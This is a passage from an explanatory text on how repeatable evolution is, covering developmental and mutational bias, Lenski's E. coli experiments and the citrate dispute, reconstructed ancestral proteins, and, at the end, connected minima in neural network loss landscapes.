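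Across 36 species and subspecies of the family, the pattern of asymmetry accounted for 77% of the variation in divergence between directions of shape change. It also accounted for 76% of the corresponding variation in mutational effects in *D. melanogaster*, although the two families separated about 64 million years ago. It accounted for only 38% of the variation in divergence among the Drosophilidae.

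Some differences in wing shape did not follow the bias closely. Rearing temperature changes the wings of *S. punctum*, but these changes did not align significantly with the asymmetry. Differences between populations from different latitudes aligned with it only moderately. Both differences mainly involve the relative width of the wing, which probably affects flight in different climates. Selection may therefore have changed relative wing width with little contribution from developmental bias.

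### Whether past selection shaped the variation

The match between variation and divergence could arise without bias directing evolution. If certain combinations of vein positions always made flies less fit, selection would keep species from evolving them. Over millions of years, selection might also favour developmental systems that rarely produce these combinations. Past selection would then have shaped both the bias and the differences between species.

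Houle and colleagues considered this explanation but noted that theoretical support for it is mixed. In some models, mutational variation evolves to match the fitness landscape, while in others it can evolve the opposite way, depending on the pattern of epistasis. Rohner and Berger take the idea more seriously. They point out that the adult size of *S. punctum* depends on how much food the larvae find, and that selection to cope with this variation could have organised wing development around changes in size. About 24% of the asymmetry lay along the change in shape that accompanies body size, significantly more than along random directions.

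Defenders of constraint can reply that most mutations affecting the wing also harm other parts of the body, leaving little of the measured variation usable, which would explain the slow evolution. But the slope would stay at about 1 only if this harm reduced the usable variation by a similar proportion in every direction. Houle and colleagues thought it implausible that harmful and potentially useful mutations would have the same pattern of effects.

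In *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings*, Rohner and Berger (2025) extended the comparison to more than 900 taxa and 185 million years. They also looked for such side effects in 71 genetic lines of *S. punctum* and found little sign of them, although their experiment might have missed weak ones.

In *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings*, Cai (2026) suggests how mutational bias and slow evolution can occur together. Cai simulated 20 populations of 500 individuals for 20,000 generations, using the mutational variation that Houle and colleagues had measured. Selection acted only on wing size, but mutations affected size and shape together, so removing mutations that gave the wrong size also removed much of the variation in shape.

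In the simulation, shape still diverged most in the directions with the most mutational variance, but about 100 times more slowly than without selection. The slowdown in real flies is closer to 10,000-fold, so the simulation explains only part of it at the settings Cai chose. As expected if selection acts on size, size in real wings has less genetic variance, relative to the variance mutation supplies, than any of the 24 shape traits Cai examined.

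Cai also simulated selection on combinations of traits that matched the mutational pattern. This left genetic variation about as concentrated in a few directions as mutational variation. Selection on size alone spread genetic variation more evenly, though not as evenly as in real flies. In Cai's account, mutation determines the pattern of divergence and selection on size limits its speed. This account assumes that the mutational pattern has stayed stable for millions of years and leaves open whether earlier selection created it.

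### Teeth and eyespots

Biologists worked out a developmental rule for mammalian molars and then tested it on other species. Kavanagh, Evans and Jernvall (2007), in *Predicting evolutionary patterns of mammalian teeth from development*, studied the lower molars of mice, which form one after another from front to back. When they separated the later molars from the first one in tissue culture, the later ones formed sooner and grew larger. They inferred that each developing molar inhibits those behind it, while signals from the surrounding tissue promote growth.

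In their model, r is the ratio of activation to inhibition. If the first molar has an area of 1, the second has an area of r and the third 2r − 1. With r = 0.8, the areas are 1, 0.8 and 0.6. With r = 0.5, the third molar disappears. As long as all three molars are present, their total area is 3r, so the second always makes up a third of it.

Two ratios describe the relative sizes of three teeth, so species could in principle be spread across a plane, but the model predicts that they will lie along a single line. Kavanagh and colleagues found that this prediction fitted 29 species of mice, rats and their relatives well. Species with different diets lay at different places on the line, which suggests that selection determined their positions within the range that development allowed. Not all mammals follow this pattern. In bears, for example, the second lower molar is typically the largest.

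Butterfly eyespots show that a shared developmental system may hardly restrict evolution. The African butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* has two eyespots on the upper surface of each forewing. They form by the same mechanism, and genes that enlarge one tend to enlarge the other, which could make it hard for selection to change their sizes in opposite directions. Beldade, Koops and Brakefield (2002), in *Developmental constraints versus flexibility in morphological evolution*, selected some lines for a larger front eyespot and a smaller rear one, and others for the reverse. Within about 25 generations, both kinds of line had evolved size combinations far outside the original range.

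Their result fits the response equation, in which a correlation between two traits slows changes in opposite directions but doesn't prevent them unless the correlation is perfect. It also shows that inferring a limit from shared development alone is risky, because two traits can look tightly linked in a natural population simply because selection has never favoured separating them.

Allen and colleagues (2008) got a different result when they selected for more gold or more black in the same two eyespots. The colours of both eyespots changed readily in the same direction but hardly at all in opposite directions. *A release from developmental bias accelerates morphological diversification in butterfly eyespots* (Brattström and colleagues, 2020) found the same restriction on colour in most related species. One genus, *Heteropsis*, had lost this restriction because different parts of its wings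 respond differently to the signal that forms the eyespots. A strong bias can therefore last a long time in some lineages and disappear in another.

### A fragile stretch of stickleback DNA

Bias can also begin in the DNA. Marine threespine sticklebacks have a bony pelvis with spines. They colonised lakes and streams independently at the end of the last ice age, and *(Non)Parallel developmental mechanisms in vertebrate appendage reduction and loss* reports that over 100 freshwater populations have since reduced or lost the pelvis. Many of these populations lack part or all of *Pel*, a stretch of DNA that switches on the gene *Pitx1* in the developing pelvis.

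A survey summarised in *Primer and interviews* found deletions overlapping *Pel* in 9 of 13 populations with a reduced pelvis and in none of 21 with a complete one. Both populations have a deletion in 36 (46%) of the 78 pairs that the 13 reduced-pelvis populations can form. The exact mutation is less repeatable, because the deletions start and end at different points.

Selection probably explains part of this repetition. *Pitx1* has other functions in the body, so a mutation that disabled the gene everywhere would do more damage than the loss of *Pel*, the switch that controls it in the pelvis. Mutation explains another part. In *DNA fragility in the parallel evolution of pelvic reduction in stickleback fish*, Xie and colleagues (2019) inserted *Pel* into artificial chromosomes in yeast. It broke roughly 25 to 50 times as often as control sequences because it contains long runs of alternating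 T and G bases, which can twist DNA into unusual structures. Repairing such a break can delete the surrounding DNA.

The fragility probably did not evolve to help sticklebacks adapt to fresh water, since selection cannot favour a trait because it may be useful later. According to Quanta Magazine's *Fragile DNA Enables New Adaptations to Evolve Quickly* (2019), Xie and her colleague David Kingsley think that the repeats may increase the activity of *Pitx1* in marine fish, helping them grow strong pelvic fins. If so, past selection preserved the repeats for this benefit, and their fragility later helped freshwater fish lose those fins.

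*Whole-genome Comparisons Identify Repeated Regulatory Changes Underlying Convergent Appendage Evolution* reports independent deletions of the same switch in most of the other fish species it examined that have a reduced pelvis. These parallels alone do not separate the effect of fragile DNA from that of selection, because a deletion that affects only the pelvis could be the least harmful way to reduce it in all these fish.

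### How mutation rates affect adaptive changes

Suppose two mutations are equally beneficial but one arises four times as often. If beneficial mutations are rare, the more frequent one spreads first in 80% of populations. The probability that the same mutation spreads first in two populations is then 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, compared with 0.50 if both arose equally often. But if the rarer mutation is four times as beneficial, the two advantages cancel and the probability returns to 0.50. Mutational bias therefore increases repeatability when it favors the more beneficial mutation or when the mutations are nearly equally beneficial, but can reduce it when it favors the less beneficial one.

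For much of the twentieth century, biologists doubted that mutation could direct adaptation in this way. J. B. S. Haldane, one of the founders of population genetics, concluded that this was possible only if mutation rates were unusually high or the variants were equally fit. Cano and colleagues reply that his argument assumes a population with enough existing variation to adapt without new mutations.

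They tested this with records of mutations that had changed amino acids during adaptation in three species. The records for baker's yeast came from laboratory populations facing salt, scarce glucose, rich food or the loss of a gene. The *E. coli* records came from 115 populations evolving under heat stress, and the tuberculosis records came from bacteria in patients that had become resistant to antibiotics. Cano and colleagues modelled the expected number of adaptive changes from codon c to amino acid a as proportional to

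f(c) × μ(c, a)ᵇ,

where f(c) is the frequency of the codon in the genome and μ(c, a) the rate of mutation from c to a. If b is 0, mutation rates have no influence. If b is 1, doubling a mutation rate doubles the expected number of adaptive changes.

| Species | Adaptive changes recorded | Estimated b | Correlation between predicted and observed counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker's yeast | 713 | 1.05 | 0.68 |
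| *E. coli* | 602 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Tuberculosis bacterium | 4,413 | 0.85 | 0.16 |

All three estimates of b are close to 1, though the tuberculosis estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 1.37). The mutation rates for yeast and *E. coli* came from separate experiments that let mutations accumulate without selection, so the agreement is not simply a result of inferring mutation rates from successful mutations.

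Individual changes can be hard to predict even when the estimate of b is near 1. Only a few mutations protect the tuberculosis bacterium from each antibiotic, and a single base change in the gene *katG* accounts for 445 of its 4,413 recorded events. General mutation rates cannot identify these few sites. When Cano and colleagues grouped the events into the six basic types of base change, the correlation with mutation rates rose to 0.93 for tuberculosis, 0.91 for *E. coli* and 0.83 for yeast. Mutation rates therefore predict adaptation in the tuberculosis bacterium very well at the level of base changes but poorly at the level of amino acids.

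Some recorded changes may have spread only because they were on the same DNA as a beneficial one. Cano and colleagues estimated that such changes made up about 24% of the yeast records and 13% of the *E. coli* records. They calculated that the effect of mutation rates would remain statistically significant unless these shares reached about 65% and 44%. All three data sets come from populations with little initial variation and little or no exchange of genes between individuals, so mutation rates may matter less in sexual species. Transitions, which swap A with G or C with T, arise more often than other base changes. Stoltzfus and McCandlish (2017) had already found, in *Mutational Biases Influence Parallel Adaptation*, that transitions were over-represented among adaptive changes that had occurred more than once, in both natural and laboratory evolution.

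The influence of mutation rates, measured by b, also depends on population size. In simulations by Cano and colleagues, b was about 1 when mutations were rare and fell towards 0 as they became more common, because fitter mutations could then overtake those that arose earlier.

Particular sites can be far more mutable than average. *Extending evolutionary forecasts across bacterial species* discusses bacteria of the genus *Pseudomonas* that repeatedly evolve a wrinkled, mat-forming type. In one species, two mutations account for 42% of the rate at which this type arises. Two independent mutants therefore have at least about a 9% chance of carrying the same mutation (0.42²/2, the value if the two mutations are equally common). Another site in this species mutates at about 5,000 times the genome's average rate.

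Mutational hotspots can make a suboptimal outcome repeatable. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* reviews cases in which biologists measured the fitness of alternative adaptive mutations. The most common mutation was often one that arose at an extremely high rate rather than the fittest. *Mutational hotspots lead to robust but suboptimal adaptive outcomes in certain environments* explains that a hotspot can keep a population from reaching fitter alternatives, much as a common RNA shape can. The effect on fitness depends on the environment, because a mutation that is less fit than the alternatives in one environment may be equally fit in another.

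A mutation bias can also use up the beneficial mutations of the kind it favours. About 54% of single-base mutations in *E. coli* are transitions, compared with 33% if all base changes were equally likely. In *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025) created strains ranging from 97% transitions to 98% transversions, the other kind of single-base mutation. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* reports that strains biased towards transversions could gain a wider range of beneficial mutations. Strains that exaggerated the normal bias had up to ten times fewer beneficial mutations available, probably because *E. coli* had already acquired many of the beneficial transitions in its past evolution.

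## Replayed evolution: what experiments and reconstructed proteins show

In experiments, populations that start from the same ancestor usually gain similar amounts of fitness, often through changes to the same genes but seldom through the same mutations. By reconstructing ancestral proteins, biologists can extend the comparison to differences that built up over hundreds of millions of years.

### Ways to replay evolution

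*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) describes three designs for experiments that replay evolution. In a parallel replay, identical populations evolve side by side under the same conditions. In an analytic replay, biologists restart evolution from frozen samples taken at different points in one population's history, to find when a particular outcome became more likely. In a historical difference experiment, populations evolve apart for a time and then adapt to the same new environment.

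Biologists use "contingency" both for chance differences between runs with the same starting point and for the dependence of an outcome on earlier events. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* uses it in the second sense, for mutations that are beneficial only if certain others came first. It reports both frequent contingency and "extreme parallelism". These are compatible because if every population acquires the first mutation, the mutation that depends on it can also repeat across populations.

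### Bacteria adapting to heat

*The Molecular Diversity of Adaptive Convergence* (2012) describes a very large parallel replay by Tenaillon, Rodríguez-Verdugo and colleagues. They kept 115 populations of *E. coli* for 2,000 generations at 42.2°C, about the highest temperature the bacteria could survive. All the populations came from a single clone that had already adapted to the same medium at 37°C. The team then sequenced one clone from each population. Fitness had risen by 42% on average.

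One line had a faulty DNA-repair gene and far more mutations than the rest, so the team excluded it. The other 114 lines had an average of 11 mutations each. How much the mutations in two lines overlapped depended on the level of description.

| What the team compared | Average overlap between two lines |
|---|---|
| Exact mutations | 2.6% |
| Genes | 20.2% |
| Operons (groups of genes that the cell switches on together) | 24.5% |
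| Functional units, such as protein complexes | 31.5% |

These figures are the share of changes that two lines have in common. The probability that two lines match completely is much lower. With 11 mutations per line and an overlap of 2.6%, most pairs share no mutations.

Different lines share mutated genes more often than they share exact mutations, partly because many different mutations in a gene can have the same effect. The gene *ybaL*, for example, mutated in 65 lines, probably because losing its function was beneficial. Two randomly chosen lines both have a mutation in this gene about 32% of the time, but seldom the same one. Tenaillon and colleagues estimated that the genes with the most point mutations contain at least 850 sites where a mutation could be beneficial. Sequencing more lines would therefore have revealed many new mutations but few additional genes with mutations.

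Epistasis also helps explain the pattern. Together, the lines had 54 mutations in six genes that affect the cell's rod shape, but no line had more than one of them. Once a line had one, the others apparently brought little further benefit or became harmful. Separate lines could therefore change the same functional unit through different mutations.

Different lines rarely shared exact mutations, but large deletions were an exception. Of 119 deletions longer than 30 bases, 82 also occurred in at least one other line. Many had end points in mobile stretches of DNA that occur at several places in the genome. Cells can accidentally recombine two copies and lose the DNA between them, so the same deletion can arise repeatedly.

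All 114 lines had a mutation in either *rpoBC*, genes for part of the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, or *rho*, a gene for a protein that stops the copying. Few lines had both, and the two kinds of mutation tended to go with different later mutations. Since 45 lines had a *rho* mutation and 69 did not, two lines picked at random would match in this respect only 52% of the time. Yet average fitness was the same for both kinds of mutation.

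The experiment was probably too short for the populations to finish adapting, so the overlap might have changed with more time.

### Twelve populations since 1988

The American biologist Richard Lenski began a much longer parallel replay in 1988, with 12 populations of *E. coli* grown from one clone. Every day, his laboratory transfers 1% of each population to fresh medium containing a little glucose, where the bacteria multiply for about 6.6 generations before the next transfer. Researchers freeze samples every 500 generations and can later revive them. By 2018, the populations had evolved for more than 65,000 generations.

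*What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that a typical population gained about 70% in fitness over the first 50,000 generations, while two typical populations differed from each other by only a few percent. All twelve populations grow faster and have larger cells than their ancestor. In *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, Blount (2011) reports that at least three genes had mutated in all twelve, although the exact changes usually differed. All twelve had also lost the ability to live on the sugar ribose, through similar deletions.

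The populations differ more in other ways. Half of them evolved much higher mutation rates. In one population, two lineages have coexisted for over 40,000 generations, one growing better on glucose and the other on acetate, a waste product of the first. The small differences in fitness between populations have also persisted, which Blount and colleagues take as a sign that the populations are climbing different peaks.

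After 2,000 generations on glucose, changes in fitness also varied about a hundred times more between populations when measured on maltose and lactose than when measured on glucose. The populations had adapted to glucose in different ways, and selection had not acted on how well they used the other sugars.

Blount adds that the shared ancestor, as well as selection, may determine which outcome repeats. The ancestor may have made some solutions much easier to reach than others, so a different ancestor might have led to another outcome just as consistently. Repetition is better evidence for selection if the repeated outcome is also the fittest one available.

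### The evolution of citrate use

The medium also contains citrate, with about 12 citrate molecules for every glucose molecule. *E. coli* can use citrate when oxygen is absent, but when oxygen is present it does not make CitT, the protein that brings citrate into the cell. Shortly before generation 31,500, some cells in one population began to grow weakly on citrate with oxygen present. Shortly after generation 33,000, much stronger citrate users became dominant, and the population grew several-fold.

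Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, considered two explanations for why citrate use took so long to evolve. It might have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time. Or earlier mutations in this population might have made the trait easier to evolve, in which case later samples should produce it more often than earlier ones.

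The team restarted the population from clones frozen at 16 points in its history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. Citrate use evolved again only in populations that started from generation 20,000 or later. No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells of 60 clones from the first 15,000 generations.

The absence of mutants among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells limits how high the ancestor's rate of mutation to citrate use could have been. If a fraction p of cells become citrate users, the probability of finding none among n cells is about e^(−pn), which is 5% when pn is 3. The ancestor's rate was therefore probably below 3 in 8.4 trillion, or 1 in 2.8 trillion. Each population reached about 500 million cells a day early in the experiment, so even at that limit it would have produced one such mutant about every 15 years. The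 daily transfer, which discarded 99% of the cells, would usually have removed it.

The main evidence for contingency is that later clones evolved the trait significantly more often than earlier ones. But even the later clones rarely evolved it. According to National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution*, only a handful of mutants appeared among 40 trillion cells tested, so the size of the increase is hard to estimate.

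The genomes showed that the trait arose when a duplication placed a copy of *citT*, the gene for the transporter, beside DNA that switches genes on when oxygen is present. Further copies then strengthened the trait. Three lineages had coexisted in the population for more than 10,000 generations before the trait arose. Blount found that some genotypes in all three could evolve citrate use, but not equally easily, which suggests that more than one earlier mutation had helped.

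*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) investigated how the effect of citrate use on fitness had changed. In the ancestor, weak citrate use was slightly beneficial, but mutations that improved growth on glucose were far more beneficial, so a rare citrate user could not compete with cells that carried them. As the population adapted to glucose, weak citrate use became harmful. Later mutations made it slightly beneficial again, and by then very beneficial glucose mutations were no longer sweeping through the population. Weak citrate users could then survive long enough to acquire mutations that made the trait highly beneficial.

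In another of Lenski's populations, a lineage whose early members were less fit eventually replaced its competitor. When Woods and colleagues ran an analytic replay of the competition from early clones, the eventual winners prevailed because they were more likely to gain mutations with large benefits. Blount and colleagues report that this difference came from a strong interaction between mutations at two sites.

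### The dispute over rarity

In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some in as few as 12 generations. They gave the bacteria citrate, either alone or with a little glucose or glycerol, and left them for at least a week between transfers. Once any other food ran out, citrate users had a large advantage. In Lenski's experiment, the bacteria received fresh glucose every day, so cells that could not use citrate still thrived.

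The closest comparison used the ancestral strain from Lenski's experiment and a medium with the same glucose and citrate concentrations, but the bacteria were transferred weekly instead of daily. Bacteria that could use citrate appeared within 63 days, but in this strain the short experiments produced only the weak form of the trait.

Van Hofwegen and colleagues argue that Lenski's daily transfers removed early citrate users before they could become common. These mutants were also slow to start growing, which put them at a disadvantage whenever fresh glucose arrived. Importing citrate also makes cells lose succinate, a useful nutrient, and a defect in Lenski's strain limits production of DctA, the protein that recovers it. Strong citrate use therefore needs another mutation. The team concludes that the trait was rare because of the experimental conditions, and rejects the suggestion that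 its appearance marked the origin of a new species.

Their results show that, under some kinds of selection, *E. coli* can evolve citrate use without tens of thousands of generations of preparation. They do not explain why later clones from Lenski's population evolved it more often than earlier clones in the same replay experiments. The probability of evolving the trait therefore depended on both the conditions and the population's history. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) still defend their interpretation, while noting that no other citrate user evolved in Lenski's experiment over another 20 years.

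The genetic mechanism seems more repeatable than the trait. The mutants that Van Hofwegen and colleagues sequenced had extra copies of *citT* or rearrangements that switched it on, much like those in Lenski's population. Strains without *citT* never evolved citrate use, and a strain without *dctA*, the gene for DctA, evolved it only once, after 134 days.

### Permissive and entrenching mutations

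A permissive mutation makes a later mutation possible by preventing the harm the later one would otherwise do, and an entrenching mutation makes an earlier one harmful to reverse. The same interaction between two mutations can have both effects.

Suppose mutation A gives a protein a new function but makes it unstable, and mutation B makes the protein more stable. Let f, the logarithm of fitness, have these values:

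| Mutations present | f |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2 |
| B only | 2 |
| A only | 1 |
| A and B | 3 |

Mutation B has no effect alone, but it is permissive because mutation A lowers f without B and raises f with it. Once the protein has both mutations, A has entrenched B, because losing B would reduce f from 3 to 1. Losing B before A appeared would have made no difference.

Selection does not favour mutation B until mutation A is present, so B can spread first only by chance. Suppose B has spread in a fifth of populations when the new function becomes useful. If only those populations acquire A, two populations chosen at random have the same outcome with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, mostly because both fail to evolve the new function. Every population that succeeds acquires B and then A, so a biologist who studied only those populations would overestimate how predictable the new function was.

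Biologists use ancestral sequence reconstruction to look for permissive mutations in ancient proteins. They infer an extinct protein's sequence from its living descendants, make the protein in the laboratory and introduce historical mutations one at a time. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a well-known example, the glucocorticoid receptor, which responds to the hormone cortisol. The receptor could tolerate one of the mutations that made it highly specific to cortisol only after a permissive mutation had occurred.

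### Alternatives to a protein's actual history

Biologists can also use a reconstructed ancestor to study what else might have evolved. In *Alternative evolutionary histories in the sequence space of an ancient protein*, Starr, Picton and Thornton (2017) studied the DNA-binding part of an ancestral steroid hormone receptor. During its history, this part switched from recognising one DNA sequence to another. The team made all 160,000 (20⁴) combinations of amino acids at four sites that touch the DNA and tested them in yeast.

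Hundreds of combinations performed the new function at least as well as the one that evolved, through various biochemical mechanisms. All of them needed permissive mutations elsewhere in the protein, but not always the ones that occurred historically. Which alternatives were easiest to reach depended on where a population started in the network of sequences with the old function. Neutral drift before the switch could therefore have changed the eventual sequence, even if selection for the new function was the same.

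Many alternatives may exist without being equally likely. In another study of ancestral DNA-binding proteins, Herrera-Álvarez and colleagues tested combinations of amino acids with different DNA sequences. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* reports that some functions were much more likely to arise than others, and that the accessible functions varied greatly between starting genotypes. These biases favoured the functions that later evolved, much as unequal frequencies favour common RNA shapes.

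Tests in yeast cannot show whether every alternative would have worked in the original animals. A receptor that binds the right DNA in yeast might be harmful in an animal's tissues, so some of the apparent alternatives may not have been viable.

### Shared ancestry, elapsed time and strong selection

Close relatives often evolve in the same way because they have many of the same genes, and mutations in those genes tend to have similar effects. Lobkovsky and Koonin cite an experiment with seven related viruses that infect bacteria. Many of the same DNA changes evolved repeatedly, even among viruses whose genomes differed by up to 7%.

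Populations that have diverged can still converge in fitness. Travisano and colleagues took a clone from each of Lenski's 12 populations after 2,000 generations on glucose. They founded three new populations from each clone and let them evolve on maltose for 1,000 generations. The clones differed greatly in fitness on maltose, but their descendants soon became much more alike in fitness. Blount and colleagues found similar results in several later experiments, although genetic differences often remained. *Effects of Genetic and Physiological Divergence* reports the same pattern in populations of a bacterium that had evolved with or without extra salt. After 1,000 generations at a higher temperature, populations with different histories had similar phenotypes but different mutations.

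Mutations that initially have no visible effect can also make later evolution less repeatable. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment in which a gene for a yellow fluorescent protein accumulated mutations that left its function unchanged. When researchers then selected for green fluorescence, populations with these hidden differences adapted faster and became fitter than populations without them. The populations with hidden differences also acquired more varied mutations, while the others tended to evolve the same few changes.

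Over longer periods, the effects of mutations change. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2022), in *Epistatic drift causes gradual decay of predictability in protein evolution*, measured the effect of every possible single amino acid change in the DNA-binding part of a series of ancestral and present-day steroid receptors spanning 700 million years of evolution. By the end of that period, the effects of most mutations bore little relation to what they had been at the start. A change that was harmful in one ancestor could become acceptable in a later one and harmful again after that.

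The effects of most mutations changed gradually and at a fairly constant rate, as expected if many weak interactions were responsible. Biologists can therefore estimate how quickly their predictions will become unreliable, even if they cannot say which mutations will be acceptable in the distant future. Two lineages that separated recently should still have mostly the same mutations available, but they share fewer as substitutions accumulate.

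Strong selection makes outcomes more repeatable if only a few mutations provide a large benefit. Lobkovsky and Koonin describe an experiment by Toprak and colleagues, who adjusted antibiotic doses as *E. coli* evolved so that the drugs kept slowing its growth by the same amount. Resistance to trimethoprim evolved only through mutations in the gene for DHFR and its control region, and the mutations appeared in a very similar order in different populations. Resistance to chloramphenicol and doxycycline involved about a dozen genes, and the exact mutations were only weakly repeatable. Selection was similarly strong in all the populations, so the difference probably came from the number of ways to become resistant.

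In *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, Xie, Pu and colleagues (2021) tested whether strong selection could overcome differences in ancestry. They reconstructed ancestors of different ages from the BCL-2 family, proteins that help control cell death by binding to other proteins. They then selected each ancestor, in several replicates, to gain or lose the ability to bind particular partners, using viruses that could multiply only if the protein they carried bound the right partners.

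Differences between replicates that started from the same protein measured chance, and any additional differences between replicates that started from different proteins measured contingency. For example, if replicates from one protein shared 40% of their mutations and replicates from two different proteins shared 10%, chance would explain the 60% that replicates from the same protein did not share, and contingency would explain the drop from 40% to 10%.

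Chance mattered at every stage, because several sets of mutations could produce the required binding. The effect of contingency grew with the evolutionary distance between the starting proteins and eventually exceeded that of chance. The most distantly related proteins acquired almost none of the same mutations, even under strong, identical selection, because substitutions during their separate histories had changed which mutations could produce the required binding.

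## Connected minima and symmetry in neural networks

Populations that evolve the same function rarely do so through the same mutations, and networks trained from different seeds reach low loss with very different weights. Since 2018, researchers have found paths of low loss between many such networks, which they had often pictured as each lying at the bottom of its own valley. Symmetry explains part of the difference in weights, because a network's units can be arranged in many equivalent ways.

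### Minima that form curves

The one-weight network described earlier, whose output is w² times its input, has two isolated minima, at w = 1 and w = −1. Suppose the network instead has two weights, x and y, and its output is xy times its input. With the same training example (input 1, desired output 1), the loss is (xy − 1)². It is zero wherever xy = 1, which gives two curves of minima, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. Every point on either curve gives the same function, because the product is always 1.

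The straight line from the minimum (2, 0.5) to the minimum (0.5, 2) leaves the curve. At its midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), the product is 1.5625 and the loss is 0.5625², or about 0.32. A path along the curve y = 1/x has zero loss throughout. But no zero-loss path connects the positive curve to the negative one, because any path between them must cross a point where x or y is zero, and the loss there is 1.

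Where training ends on a curve depends on where it starts. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and on this loss it changes the weights at the rates

dx/dt = −2(xy − 1)y
dy/dt = −2(xy − 1)x.

The rate of change of x² − y² is 2x(dx/dt) − 2y(dy/dt). The two terms cancel, so x² − y² keeps its starting value. A run that starts at (1, 0) ends at about (1.27, 0.79), and one that starts at (2, 0) ends at about (2.06, 0.49). The sign of x + y also stays the same and determines which of the two curves the run reaches. If x + y is exactly zero, the run stalls at (0, 0).

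Steps of ordinary size change x² − y² slightly. Each step multiplies it by 1 − η²g², where η is the learning rate and g is 2(xy − 1). With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step from (1, 0) reduces x² − y² from 1 to 0.96.

### How a spare unit joins the curves

The two-weight network has one hidden unit, a node between the input and the output, with incoming weight x and outgoing weight y. With a second hidden unit, the network multiplies its input by x₁y₁ + x₂y₂. A path of zero loss then connects the positive curve to the negative one.

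| Step | x₁ | y₁ | x₂ | y₂ | x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start on the positive curve | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Prepare the second unit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Transfer the work to it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse the idle first unit | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Transfer the work back | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch off the second unit | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the weights change at a steady rate between rows, the total stays at 1 throughout. *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar manoeuvre for XOR, which means detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. A network with two hidden units can solve XOR, and so can the same network with the units swapped. On every path between these two arrangements, the network misclassifies at least one input at some point, unless a third unit stands in while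 the other two change places.

### Paths between trained networks

The loss barrier measures how far the loss rises on the straight line between two networks with weights A and B:

barrier = max over λ of { L(λA + (1 − λ)B) − [λL(A) + (1 − λ)L(B)] },

where λ runs from 0 to 1. Subtracting the interpolated loss in square brackets prevents a simple difference in loss between A and B from counting as a barrier. For (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), the barrier is about 0.32. Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier is close to zero. They have mode connectivity in the wider sense if any path between them, straight or curved, keeps the loss low.

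Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, found curved paths by training the curve itself. They fixed two trained networks, A and B, as the ends and used a third set of weights, C, to bend the path:

path(t) = (1 − t)²A + 2t(1 − t)C + t²B.

At each training step, they picked a random t between 0 and 1, measured the network's loss at that point on the path, and moved C to reduce it. In the two-weight example, setting C to (0.75, 0.75) lowers the highest loss on the path from (2, 0.5) to (0.5, 2) from 0.32 to about 0.0002.

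They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small images sorted into 10 and 100 classes, respectively. VGG and ResNet are families of image-recognition networks.

| Network and data | Test error of the trained networks | Highest on the straight line | Highest on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7% | 90% | 7% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 6% | 80% | 6% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 29–30% | 99% | 31% |
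| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 24% | 99% | 26% |

Random guessing would give 90% error with 10 classes and 99% with 100, so on most of these straight lines the worst network is no better than guessing. But the networks along the curve between the same two endpoints stay almost as accurate as the endpoints.

Draxler and colleagues found such paths independently, using a method from chemistry. They placed a chain of networks along the straight line between two trained ones. They moved each network in the chain to reduce its loss, but only at right angles to the chain, so that the networks did not slide to the two ends. Where the loss still rose between two neighbouring networks, they inserted another. They used ten trained networks for each design. In the deep networks, test error rose along the paths by at most 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on CIFAR-100.

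These paths are not perfectly flat. For one deep network on CIFAR-100, the training loss rose eightfold, from 0.010 at the ends to 0.081 at the highest point, but stayed far below the loss of about 4.6 for an untrained network. Draxler and colleagues found that these barriers generally shrank as networks became wider and deeper. The measured barriers are upper limits, since a better search might find a lower path.

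### Why surplus weights leave surfaces of minima

If a network has one output, fitting a training example exactly imposes one equation on the weights. With P weights and n examples, the solutions usually form a surface of P − n dimensions. For the two-weight network, this gives 2 − 1 = 1 dimension, a curve, and for the version with two hidden units it gives 4 − 1 = 3. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, the surface would have 950,000 dimensions. Neutral networks are the nearest biological counterpart, although the weight settings on a solution surface need to produce the same outputs only on the training data.

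Garipov and colleagues trained two paths, each with a single sharp bend, between the same pair of VGG-16 networks. The bends ended up 29.6 units apart in weight space, compared with 50 units between the networks themselves. The low-loss region therefore has room for many different paths.

The minima of (xy − 1)² form two separate curves, so counting dimensions doesn't show that a surface of minima is in one piece. According to Baturin (2026), in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*, Nguyen proved that the minima are connected for deep networks with piecewise-linear units that are wide enough for the number of training examples. In such networks, a path that never rises above a given loss connects any two settings at or below that loss.

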